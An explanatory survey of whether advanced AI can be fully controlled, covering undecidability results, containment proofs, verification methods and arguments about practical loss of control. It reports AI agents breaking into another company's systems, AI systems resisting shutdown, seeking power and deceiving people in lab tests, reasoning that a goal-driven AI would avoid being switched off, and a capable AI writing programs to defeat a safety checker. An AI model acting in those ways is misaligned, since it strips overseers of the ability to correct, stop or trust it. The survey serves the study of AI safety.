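# Can advanced AI be fully controlled, and is a stable human-AI equilibrium a coherent safety goal?

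## What full control, verification and equilibrium mean

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm, and one of its oldest questions is whether people could stay in control of a machine much more capable than they are. Some researchers hold that nobody could fully control such a system or prove it safe. Others answer that engineers can make control good enough without making it perfect, and a few would aim instead for a lasting arrangement between humans and advanced AI that both sides have reason to keep. The question became pressing in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI developers how people were to "retain power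 forever" over entities far more powerful than themselves. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* covered a post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity might lose control of it. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, said an AI takeover was about as likely as not if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

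### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs mental work at about the human level, but definitions differ on how much of that work it must cover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires a system to equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) requires only most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

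"Superintelligence" covers a wide range of systems. In the essay that opens his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes a "minimal superintelligence", which barely qualifies for the term, from the most powerful agents that mature science could build. He wants people to get safe help from the weaker kind before anyone attempts the stronger. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that no one can fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps redesigning itself to become more capable, and reasons that anyone who could handle it could handle the easier cases. But showing that the worst case is hopeless would not show that the easier ones are. Yampolskiy leaves those for later work, and adds that advancing technology will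 eventually force people to face the hardest case.

An aligned system has goals that fit what its developers, its users or people in general want. Those groups want different things, so calling a system aligned is incomplete without saying with whom. Control is the ability to influence what a system does, which for Bengio and colleagues includes adjusting or halting it when it acts in unwanted ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, treat alignment with the developer as sufficient but not necessary for control. In their view, a system that robustly pursues its developers' objectives stays controllable, while a system with other objectives might still be controllable if the safety measures around it are strong enough. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether any measures could be strong enough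 for a highly capable system.

Full control is a guarantee, with no exceptions and no time limit, that humans can direct, correct and stop an AI system. Sufficient control allows some risk of serious failure, as long as that risk is low enough to accept.

Systems engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a finished system meets its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification captures what people need. Casper and Mindermann accept any qualitative or quantitative justification that a system meets its specification, so a good test record might count. The argument about full control depends on a stricter sense of verification, which is to establish by proof or exhaustive check that a system has a stated property. Yampolskiy gives the example of a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. The game has only a few thousand board positions, so a programmer can check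 them all and confirm that the program never makes an illegal move. Nobody can do the same for a system that accepts any text or image as input, and computer scientists have proved that for many properties, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has the property. Even perfect verification would show only that the system meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

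Loss of control has no agreed definition. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary words the second condition as having no clear path to regaining control. Both wordings exclude a system that misbehaves briefly before its operators switch it off. Uuk and colleagues use a broader definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Russell called the July break-in a loss of control, which fits the broader definition better because OpenAI regained control of its systems.

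Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) propose a scale to address this confusion in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. They reviewed published scenarios and plotted twelve of them by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

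People can also lose control without any AI system defying them. Bengio and colleagues use "passive loss of control" for cases where society relies on AI so heavily for its decisions that human control weakens. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power as loss of control, even if the result is bad, and reserves the term for systems that gain power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended. Disempowerment is a broader term for humans losing effective influence over their future, whether or not they survive.

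### Four kinds of control

People disagree about whether control is possible partly because they have different ideas of what a controlled machine would do. Yampolskiy's 2020 preprint, *On Controllability of AI*, and the journal version two years later distinguish four kinds of control using one example, in which a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

| Kind of control | What the car does | What the passenger still decides | What the AI decides |
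|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway | Whether and when the car stops | Nothing beyond carrying out the order |
| Implicit | Stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder | Whether the car stops | Where and when stopping is safe |
| Aligned | Pulls in at the first rest stop, on the guess that the passenger needs a toilet | The purpose, if the AI guesses it correctly | What the passenger meant, and how to bring it about |
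| Delegated | Waits for no command and stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good | Nothing | The goal as well as the means |

Each row of the table gives the system more discretion and the human less authority. Literal obedience is dangerous, as the car stopped in fast traffic shows, and sometimes impossible. A system cannot obey the order "Disobey my orders", for example, because obeying it would mean disobeying it. Discretion solves both problems, but at the expense of human control. Uuk and colleagues, who call aligned control "intention-based control" to distinguish it from alignment in general, describe the two middle kinds as a trade-off between safety and control. They conclude that no one can fully control a system with some autonomy, because people cannot reliably control actions they cannot predict.

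The delegated car also complicates the idea that alignment is sufficient for control. Even if the car's only goal is the passenger's good, the passenger is not in charge. Alignment secures control only when people want to stay in charge and the system acts on that preference.

Yampolskiy concludes from his scheme that neither following human orders nor overruling them provides both control and safety. Humans give mistaken and sometimes malicious orders, so a system that follows them will do unsafe things, while a system that overrules them takes control away from humans. This notion of safety is so strict that any car with a human driver fails to meet it. The scheme also covers only the response to a single command, not what happens next. A passenger who can say "no, drive on" and have the car comply keeps a good deal of authority, even if the car first guessed that the passenger wanted a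 toilet stop. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, and much of the hope for controlling systems that act on their own judgement depends on it.

### How strong a claim about control is

"We can control advanced AI" may mean that control will last forever, that its probability of failure is no higher than some stated limit, or that it has not failed yet. People on opposite sides of the debate often defend different claims among these three.

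Russell's question to the companies and Yampolskiy's thesis are both about the guarantee. Carlsmith calls a world that is forever secure from loss of control "permanent safety", but he declines to make it his goal because he thinks demanding it means trying to control the future too tightly. He instead counts the alignment problem as solved once someone has safe access to the main benefits of superintelligence and no loss of control has yet occurred, even if one is about to occur elsewhere.

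Engineering claims usually allow some probability of failure. Such a claim needs a figure for that probability, a period and a definition of failure. If control fails with probability *p* in each year, independently of other years, it lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 1 per cent a year leaves a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century, and a risk of 0.1 per cent leaves about 90 per cent. Over unlimited time, any constant risk, however small, brings failure with certainty. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2 per cent, so control has at least a 98 per cent chance of never failing. Sufficient control over a long future therefore requires either that risk keeps falling as AI systems grow more capable or that their capabilities eventually stop growing.

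A record of success is weaker evidence than it looks. A thousand independent trials without a failure are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate of about 0.3 per cent, and that holds only if later trials resemble the earlier ones. With AI they may not, because Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour under test may not carry over. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties that could lead to loss of control, such as strategic deception, and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real deployment. This weakens both the claim that laboratory demonstrations prove danger and the claim that present systems prove safety. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Uuk and colleagues warn that evidence at one level of capability does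 not settle the question for more capable systems.

A proof that no guarantee is possible would not refute the probabilistic claim. Yampolskiy recognises this and adds a further premise. He writes that the best people can hope for is "safer AI", and that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where the survival of humanity is at stake. That premise is a judgement about which risks are acceptable and does not follow from any theorem.

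### Two senses of equilibrium

Researchers who doubt that humans could keep control of a superintelligence sometimes propose a stable equilibrium between humans and AI as the goal instead. The term "stable equilibrium" has two technical meanings.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. If everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right. For two parties playing *s* and *t*, with payoffs *A* and *B*, the pair is a Nash equilibrium when *A*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *A*(*s*′, *t*) for every alternative *s*′ and *B*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *B*(*s*, *t*′) for every alternative *t*′. This definition assumes fixed payoffs and covers only changes made by one party at a time.

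A state is dynamically stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable in this sense because it rolls back when nudged, while one balanced on top of an upturned bowl rolls away. This kind of stability does not require anyone to make choices or have payoffs.

An arrangement may satisfy the Nash condition and still be fragile. Bank customers who all leave their savings in place are in a Nash equilibrium, because none of them gains by withdrawing alone. If a rumour leads enough of them to withdraw, the others do better to follow, and the bank fails. Between humans and AI, the Nash condition is met if neither side would gain by breaking the arrangement while the other kept to it. Dynamic stability means that the arrangement would recover from a shock, such as a breach by one side or the arrival of a much stronger model. Neither property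 makes an arrangement good for the people in it, which is one reason to ask whether equilibrium is a sound goal.

### The positions

"Impossible" is also ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguished between a mathematical proof from stated axioms and the admission "I can't see any way to do that". The argument from undecidability is meant to prove that no algorithm can correctly sort every possible program into safe and unsafe. The argument from capability is a practical judgement that a system that outthinks its keepers would find a way round any restraints they devised. Some who accept one or both also predict that such a system would almost certainly kill everyone, which is a further claim about what it would want and do. Defenders of sufficient control accept that some risk will remain and expect engineering to reduce it to a tolerable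 level. Advocates of a legal and economic bargain would give AI systems rights and a share in trade, so that both sides gain more from peace than from conflict. Others expect coexistence to depend on the AI systems' motives, or on a balance among many of them. Sceptics of any such settlement doubt that it would last once AI systems no longer need anything humans can offer.

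## The case that safety cannot be proved for every program

The mathematical case against full control rests on work from the 1930s, when Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can answer certain yes-or-no questions about computer programs in every case. An AI system is a program, and whether it will hurt anyone is a question about what that program does. Several researchers have concluded, correctly, that no procedure can sort every possible AI into safe and unsafe. It is less clear what this implies for an AI deliberately designed to be checkable.

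### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that adds two numbers finishes, while one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number never does. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has proved or refuted it, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop.

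Running a program can show that it stops but not that it will run forever, because a program still going after a year might stop in the next second. Pérez-Acle compares this to waiting for a kettle, which can confirm that the kettle boils but not that it never will.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. Suppose a programmer had one, called Halts. She could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses Halts to check whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. If Halts returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts returns "runs forever", Contrary stops. When she gives Contrary its own text, whichever answer Halts returns about Contrary is wrong, so Halts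 cannot exist.

A question of this kind is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every input. Undecidability is a property of an infinite collection of cases, and many individual cases are easy to decide, such as whether the adding program stops.

In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem shows that a property is undecidable if it depends only on a program's behaviour and some programs have it while others lack it. One example is whether a password checker accepts exactly one password. The theorem does not cover whether a program is longer than a hundred lines, which depends on the program's text and can be checked by counting.

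The proof shows that a method for deciding whether any given program has the property would also solve the halting problem. Take a program that has the property, and put an unrelated computation in front of it. If the computation finishes, the combined program then behaves as the original did and has the property. If it never finishes, the combined program does nothing. Suppose that a program that does nothing lacks the property (if it has the property, the same argument works with "has" and "lacks" exchanged). Then the combined program has the property only if the computation finishes, so anyone who could always tell whether it has the property could also tell whether the computation finishes.

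### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes the state of the world, *D*, as its input and acts on the world through its output. To contain it, in their sense, is to stop it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and to let it act otherwise. They divide the task between two functions. Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans and FALSE if not. Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the run in the first case and allows it in the second. Control depends on Harm, so they set out to show that nobody can write Harm:

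1. Suppose that Harm exists, always finishes and is correct for every program and every input.
2. Take any Turing machine *T* and any input *I*. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and this one runs sealed off from the world, so running it cannot hurt anyone.
3. Write a program HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) that first runs *T* on *I*. If that run finishes, it calls HarmHumans(), a routine that does harm people and takes a finite time.
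4. HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) therefore harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
5. Give HaltHarm and the pair (*T*, *I*) to Harm. It returns TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every machine and input. Turing proved that nothing can, so Harm does not exist.

The proof is sound, but so far it concerns programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program supplied to it as data. In support, they quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. If a person can work through any program by hand, a superintelligence surely can. They also assume that *D* includes every input a universal machine could run and that the program's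 language contains the operation HarmHumans().

The assumption is reasonable, but a system that can simulate any program will not necessarily do harm when the simulation ends. For example, a program could simulate whatever machine it is given and then print the word "done". That program is universal, yet a reader can confirm from its text that it never calls HarmHumans() on any input. The conclusion follows only for a system that would carry out HaltHarm if given the instructions. For such a system, even a checker built specifically for it could not give the right verdict in every situation. The proof does not rule out verifying that an AI would reliably refuse the harmful last step.

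Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment, which requires the controller to let every harmless run go ahead. A machine sealed in a metal cage with no connections would not count as contained, since the cage blocks harmless runs too. They object that isolation would forgo the benefits of superintelligence, while any channel of communication would bring back some risk. They prove that perfectly sorting harmful runs from harmless ones is impossible, and in the abstract of the 2021 journal version they call only "total containment" impossible.

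Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, since "displays superintelligence" is a non-trivial property of programs. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program plays good chess. But evidence can still justify confidence about an undecidable property, and people rank chess programs by having them play. The paper makes the same point with smartphones. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear launch, but people use their phones without worrying about it. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, and they acknowledge that computability theory cannot be used to answer that question.

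The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) when the journal article attracted press coverage. The response accepts that the article is about a mathematical impossibility but maintains that it does not rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Rice's theorem is one part of Yampolskiy's larger argument that none of his four kinds of control can guarantee both safety and control.

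He bases a proof about literal obedience on the order "Disobey!", which resembles the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Whatever the AI does, it fails to follow the order, so control is incomplete.

The paradox of contradictory orders does not show that a system is dangerous. It applies equally to a dog, a soldier or a voice-operated appliance, and an appliance that responds to such an order with an error message makes nobody less safe. Intelligence is irrelevant, since a more capable system is no worse at following a contradictory order than a simple one. The paradox also depends on letting people give orders about orders. A machine that accepts only "stop", "slower" and "left" can obey every command it accepts. The paradox refutes only the idea that control means obedience to every possible sentence. Full control, as a guarantee that people can direct, correct and stop a system,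 does not require the system to satisfy contradictory requests.

Yampolskiy's argument about delegation is more substantial. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy replies that such people would be so different from present-day humans that the AI would in effect be working for someone else. He adds that a superintelligent adviser must have different values from ours, since an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This last claim is mistaken, because a doctor can share a patient's wish to get well and still be useful by knowing more about how to do it. The worry that an AI might extrapolate people's wishes too far is serious, but it concerns a particular design and is not an impossibility proof.

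He regards the intermediate kinds of control as trade-offs that guarantee neither safety nor control. But he allows that a system could give up some capability in return for some control and still be "very beneficial", with only limited risk. Defenders of sufficient control hope for something close to this.

Yampolskiy's argument from unverifiability draws on software engineering, where neither testing nor proof gives complete assurance. He quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about his own code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". He also draws on control theory, where Conant and Ashby proved that a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence because they cannot model one. But the theorem describes the best possible regulator, and cruder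 devices often do one job well enough. A fuse prevents fires without modelling the appliances on the circuit. Whether any such device would work against a system trying to get around it is a practical question.

Yampolskiy writes that a solution to the control problem would imply that several established results are wrong. This is true only if the solution is guaranteed to work in every case, and not if it leaves a small risk. The results he collects support his conclusion that only "safer AI" is attainable, but they do not indicate whether the remaining risk would be one in ten or one in a billion.

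### Limits for finite machines

The halting problem concerns computers with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without stopping, it must have repeated a state, and without new input it will loop forever. In principle, a checker with enough time could therefore decide any question about its behavior. Several works from 2026 argue that this helps less with proving safety than it seems to.

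Pérez-Acle proves that checking whether a program will perform some forbidden operation can take about as many steps as the program has states. A checker can always decide whether the operation will happen within *T* steps by running the program for *T* steps. But any checker that is always right must run for almost that long on at least one program, which runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes earlier, the program has time to make the prediction wrong. For programs with *m* bits of memory, the number of steps needed can be of the order of 2ᵐ, which at 300 bits exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The checker must also have about as much memory as the programs it checks.

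Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gathers similar results about the difficulty of checking particular kinds of system:

| What someone wants to check | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Simple properties of a neural network built from ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | NP-complete |
| Whether a sufficiently expressive policy for choosing actions meets a strict safety requirement | coNP-complete |
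| Whether a finite system meets a specification of its behaviour over time | PSPACE-complete |
| Simple properties of an idealised transformer, the kind of network behind large language models | EXPSPACE-complete |
| A non-trivial property of a sufficiently expressive general program | Undecidable |

For NP-complete and coNP-complete problems, every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the system. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard. For EXPSPACE-complete problems, mathematicians have proved that the memory required grows exponentially in the worst case. Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results and that many restricted systems may be easy to check. Engineers regularly solve large practical instances of NP-complete problems, such as timetabling. If the usual conjectures in complexity theory are true, the results in the table rule out an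 efficient general method for these tasks. They do not show that the networks people build are among the hard cases.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a more ambitious claim. For systems with unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For finite systems, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure, meaning every finite set of objects with relations among them. The proof again uses the halting problem. A logical statement can describe a complete run of a given machine as a grid of times and tape positions, ending when the machine stops. Some finite grid fits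 the description if the machine halts, and none does if it runs forever. Anyone who could always confirm that no finite grid fits could therefore confirm that a machine never halts.

Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible configurations of hardware and environment, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. He accepts that exhaustive search would show whether any single configuration is safe, but points out that the search can be PSPACE-hard. He infers that no verification method can be sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in a reasonable time) all at once.

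A developer, however, needs a proof about the machine in front of her, not about every possible machine. Gumbau Mezquita answers that a system able to rewrite itself might become any of them, so his case depends heavily on his proofs about self-modification. He considers rules that turn each program into a modified successor, and shows that for certain rules no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change leaves its safety status unchanged. He then infers that even when a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be, and that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

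His own example contradicts that inference. In it, a "safe" program is one that gives an answer to every input, and the modification deletes every answer except the one for input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next will not be. No algorithm can decide whether the present version is safe, but the inference takes that as given. The conclusion does hold for other modification rules, such as those that bring into use a part of the program's behaviour that the earlier certificate did not cover. So a certificate for one version does not automatically extend to the next, which matters for any AI that keeps learning. But a system can be certified and still keep changing. If a fixed outer program blocks the forbidden action and nothing inside can alter that program, the rest may be rewritten indefinitely.

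### The limits of any rulebook

Pérez-Acle also asks what a checker can confirm when it has unlimited time. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Every approval or refusal must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The gatekeeper could enforce any of three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, its published output must never depend on a secret, or it must eventually answer every request.

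Anyone can prove that a program breaks the first rule by running it until the forbidden operation occurs, but no system of certificates covers every program that obeys the rule. The other two rules have no complete system of certificates for either compliance or violation. Two outputs that match so far may differ later, and a program that has answered a thousand requests may never answer the next.

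For any sound rulebook that takes *n* bits to write down, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about *n* bits that the rulebook fails to approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. No such certificate can exist under a sound rulebook, so the program searches forever and never performs the operation. A longer rulebook would approve this program but fail to approve another one constructed the same way.

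To see how often such trouble arises by chance, he generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer. About 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, with 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for only 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. But when he set eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, only the checker that ran its opponent for the whole time allowed was ever right.

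Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial rather than typical". How serious it is for AI therefore depends largely on whether the system under inspection is more like a random program or an opponent. Unlike ordinary software, a capable AI that wanted to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper would have reason to write the programs that the gatekeeper handles worst. His random programs are also very different from trained neural networks, and he warns against using the rates to draw conclusions about AI systems in use.

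### Building systems that can be checked

All these theorems apply to a checker that must work on arbitrary programs. Developers can choose what they build, and Yampolskiy accepts that AI safety researchers who say so are correct in theory. He quotes Russell, who wrote that if the task were to work out how to control a finished intelligent machine, "we would be toast", but that fortunately this is not the task.

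Yampolskiy expects practice to be different. In his 2020 preprint he noted that a leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there might draw 100. He estimated that if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, the chance that one of them would build the first AGI would be about 9 per cent, leaving a 91 per cent chance of facing an "arbitrary" AI. This is a rough guess based on conference attendance. He also wrongly treats an AI built without attention to safety as an arbitrary program in the mathematical sense. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on all programs, but some method may still be able to check a carelessly built one. His underlying concern is more persuasive than his arithmetic, since developers under pressure to produce capable systems may not choose designs that anyone can verify.

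A developer who wants verification can use a sound checker, which never approves an unsafe program but may reject safe ones. Suppose a program controls equipment in a chemical plant and the forbidden instruction is RELEASE, which opens a valve. The checker draws a flow chart of the program and treats every test in it as able to go either way. It approves the program only if no route leads from the start to RELEASE.

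| Program | Does it ever release? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Read the temperature. If it is above 30 degrees, switch the fan on; otherwise switch it off. Repeat forever. | No | Approved |
| B: Read a whole number *n*. If *n*² + *n* is odd, RELEASE; otherwise switch the fan off. | No, because *n*² + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is always even | Rejected |
| C: Go through the even numbers from 4. At the first that is not the sum of two primes, RELEASE. | Nobody knows | Rejected |

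The checker is sound because any run of a program follows some route through its chart. If no route reaches RELEASE, no run does. Program A passes even though it never halts, so the checker can approve a program without establishing that it stops. Program B is safe, but the checker has no rule for odd and even numbers, so it rejects B. An engineer could add such a rule, and B would then pass, but to approve C she would need a proof of Goldbach's conjecture.

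The same method deals with HaltHarm. Its chart has a route from the simulation of *T* to the harmful step, so the checker rejects HaltHarm for every *T*, including machines that never halt and so would have harmed nobody. This creates no contradiction, because a rejection means only that the checker found no proof of safety. Pérez-Acle lists several checkers of this kind already in use. One, for a technology called eBPF, admits small programs into the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe. Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires every program to arrive with a proof that the recipient can check.

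Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI on this principle by starting with a finite set of components and operations proved to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, but leaves out many others that also have it. They consider it essential that the system always reach a final state, as reflected in the title of the peer-reviewed version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025).

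An ordinary neural network meets that condition because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each input. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle check the output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs, but this would take far too long for inputs of realistic size. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a separate "judge" function that checks each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute, so everything the system returns passes the judge's check.

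Loops are a problem because they may never end. A language model produces text piece by piece and might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They suggest keeping the number of possible final states to about 32 so that specialists could examine each one.

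Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting does not make a system aligned, but only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is. Program A also shows that halting is not necessary for safety. The filter's main weakness is its judge. Melo and colleagues illustrate the idea with an image classifier whose output must be a number between 0 and 1. A designer can guarantee that range with a simple mathematical function, but this does not guarantee that the classifier is right about what is in the picture. To tell whether an AI's advice will harm someone, a judge would have to predict how people will act on it, and they assume that such a judge already exists.

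### What the provable systems could do

Critics reply that the systems people can prove safe may be too weak to be useful. Alfonseca and colleagues note that formal verification works when programs and their inputs are tightly restricted, as in train scheduling. In their view, a superintelligence would have to run programs written in a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. Gumbau Mezquita sees a similar conflict between safety and generality. He thinks that only a system that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is no longer general.

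The difficulty of verifying a program depends on what that program does, so Program A would be just as easy to verify in a language that can express any computation. The loss of useful programs is a more serious concern, and Pérez-Acle measured it on a small scale. He took every machine with three, four and five states and applied a very simple sound rule, approving a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The rule approved 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. When the safety requirement was keeping a secret, the share approved by the simplest rule fell from 35.3 per cent to 10.9 per cent. Better rules would approve more, and machines this small could be sorted perfectly by other means. The figures therefore show that a crude rule rejects a larger share of safe machines as systems grow, but they do not measure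 any limit on what careful engineers could prove.

The theorems understate the problem in one respect, because they assume that someone has already defined harm precisely enough for a machine to recognise it. RELEASE is a single operation that a checker can look for, and Alfonseca and colleagues likewise put HarmHumans() into the program by name. But any harm done by an AI that gives medical advice or writes software for others would come through a long chain of events outside the machine. A proof might establish that the AI sends data only through an approved channel. To prove that nothing it sends will hurt anyone, the prover would also need an accurate model of the people who receive it.

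These impossibility results still leave people several options. People can refuse to run any program that has not been proved safe. A gatekeeper also does not have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that it can meet all its obligations if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. People can also intervene while a program is running. A monitor can intercept RELEASE when a program tries to execute it, without having to predict the attempt, provided that the monitor can recognise the forbidden action and the program cannot bypass it.

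A proof about one system would protect people only from that system. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that someone could take a verified AI, remove whatever made it safe and distribute the altered copy so widely that nobody could recall it. Theorems about checking programs have no bearing on whether people could prevent this. No theorem rules out that engineers might one day prove an important safety property of a particular system more capable than themselves, which is the hope behind current proposals for provably safe AI. The mathematics does rule out a general method that could examine any AI and always judge correctly whether it is safe.

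## The case that a more capable system cannot be held under control in practice

Computability theory does not rule out a proof about one carefully designed system, so the practical case against control concerns the systems developers are likely to build and the people who would supervise them. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, made this case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it increasingly absorbs power instead of giving it to its owner as a tool would. He expects that whoever built superintelligence first would not control it for long, if at all. This prediction of lost power is weaker than the prediction of extinction made by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California.

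### What meaningful human control requires

Aguirre defines "meaningful human control" by five properties. The table applies them to an imaginary AI that orders stock for a supermarket chain.

| Property | What the supermarket's managers could do |
|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | Understand what the AI is ordering and why |
| Goal modification | Change its aim, for example from lowest cost to least waste |
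| Behavioural boundaries | Set limits it cannot cross, such as £1 million of spending a day |
| Decision override | Cancel a particular order |
| Emergency shutdown | Switch the whole system off at any moment |

Because the definition requires all five properties, a system that people could stop but not understand would fail it. Aguirre's conclusion is therefore easier to support than the claim that nobody could switch a superintelligence off. Doctors, for example, could always stop prescribing aspirin, though they prescribed it for some seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. But the properties also depend on each other. A manager who does not understand a system's decision has no particular reason to cancel it, and one who cannot tell that something has gone wrong will not shut the system down.

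### Control as a contest

Aguirre gives three arguments that superintelligence would lack these properties. One is that control is inherently adversarial, because it sets people against something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are. He expects whatever constraints they start with to fail.

Russell made an earlier argument of this kind, which he called the gorilla problem. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. Russell asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes an even earlier warning, from Turing in 1951, that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

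The comparison with gorillas shows that a gap in intelligence can determine who holds power even when the stronger party means no harm, since part of the threat to gorillas comes from people who clear forests for their own purposes. But it leaves out an important human advantage. Unlike gorillas, who had no part in making humans, AI developers can design a system, choose its goals and test it before release, although they may do these things badly.

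The conflict can arise without malice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will gather resources and defend itself against interference, because both help it reach the objective. If the supermarket AI's only goal is to keep the shelves full, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because the shelves would then go empty. Aguirre also points to existing AI systems that have sought power, deceived people and resisted shutdown. Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tests, so the doubts Uuk and colleagues raised about such studies apply to it.

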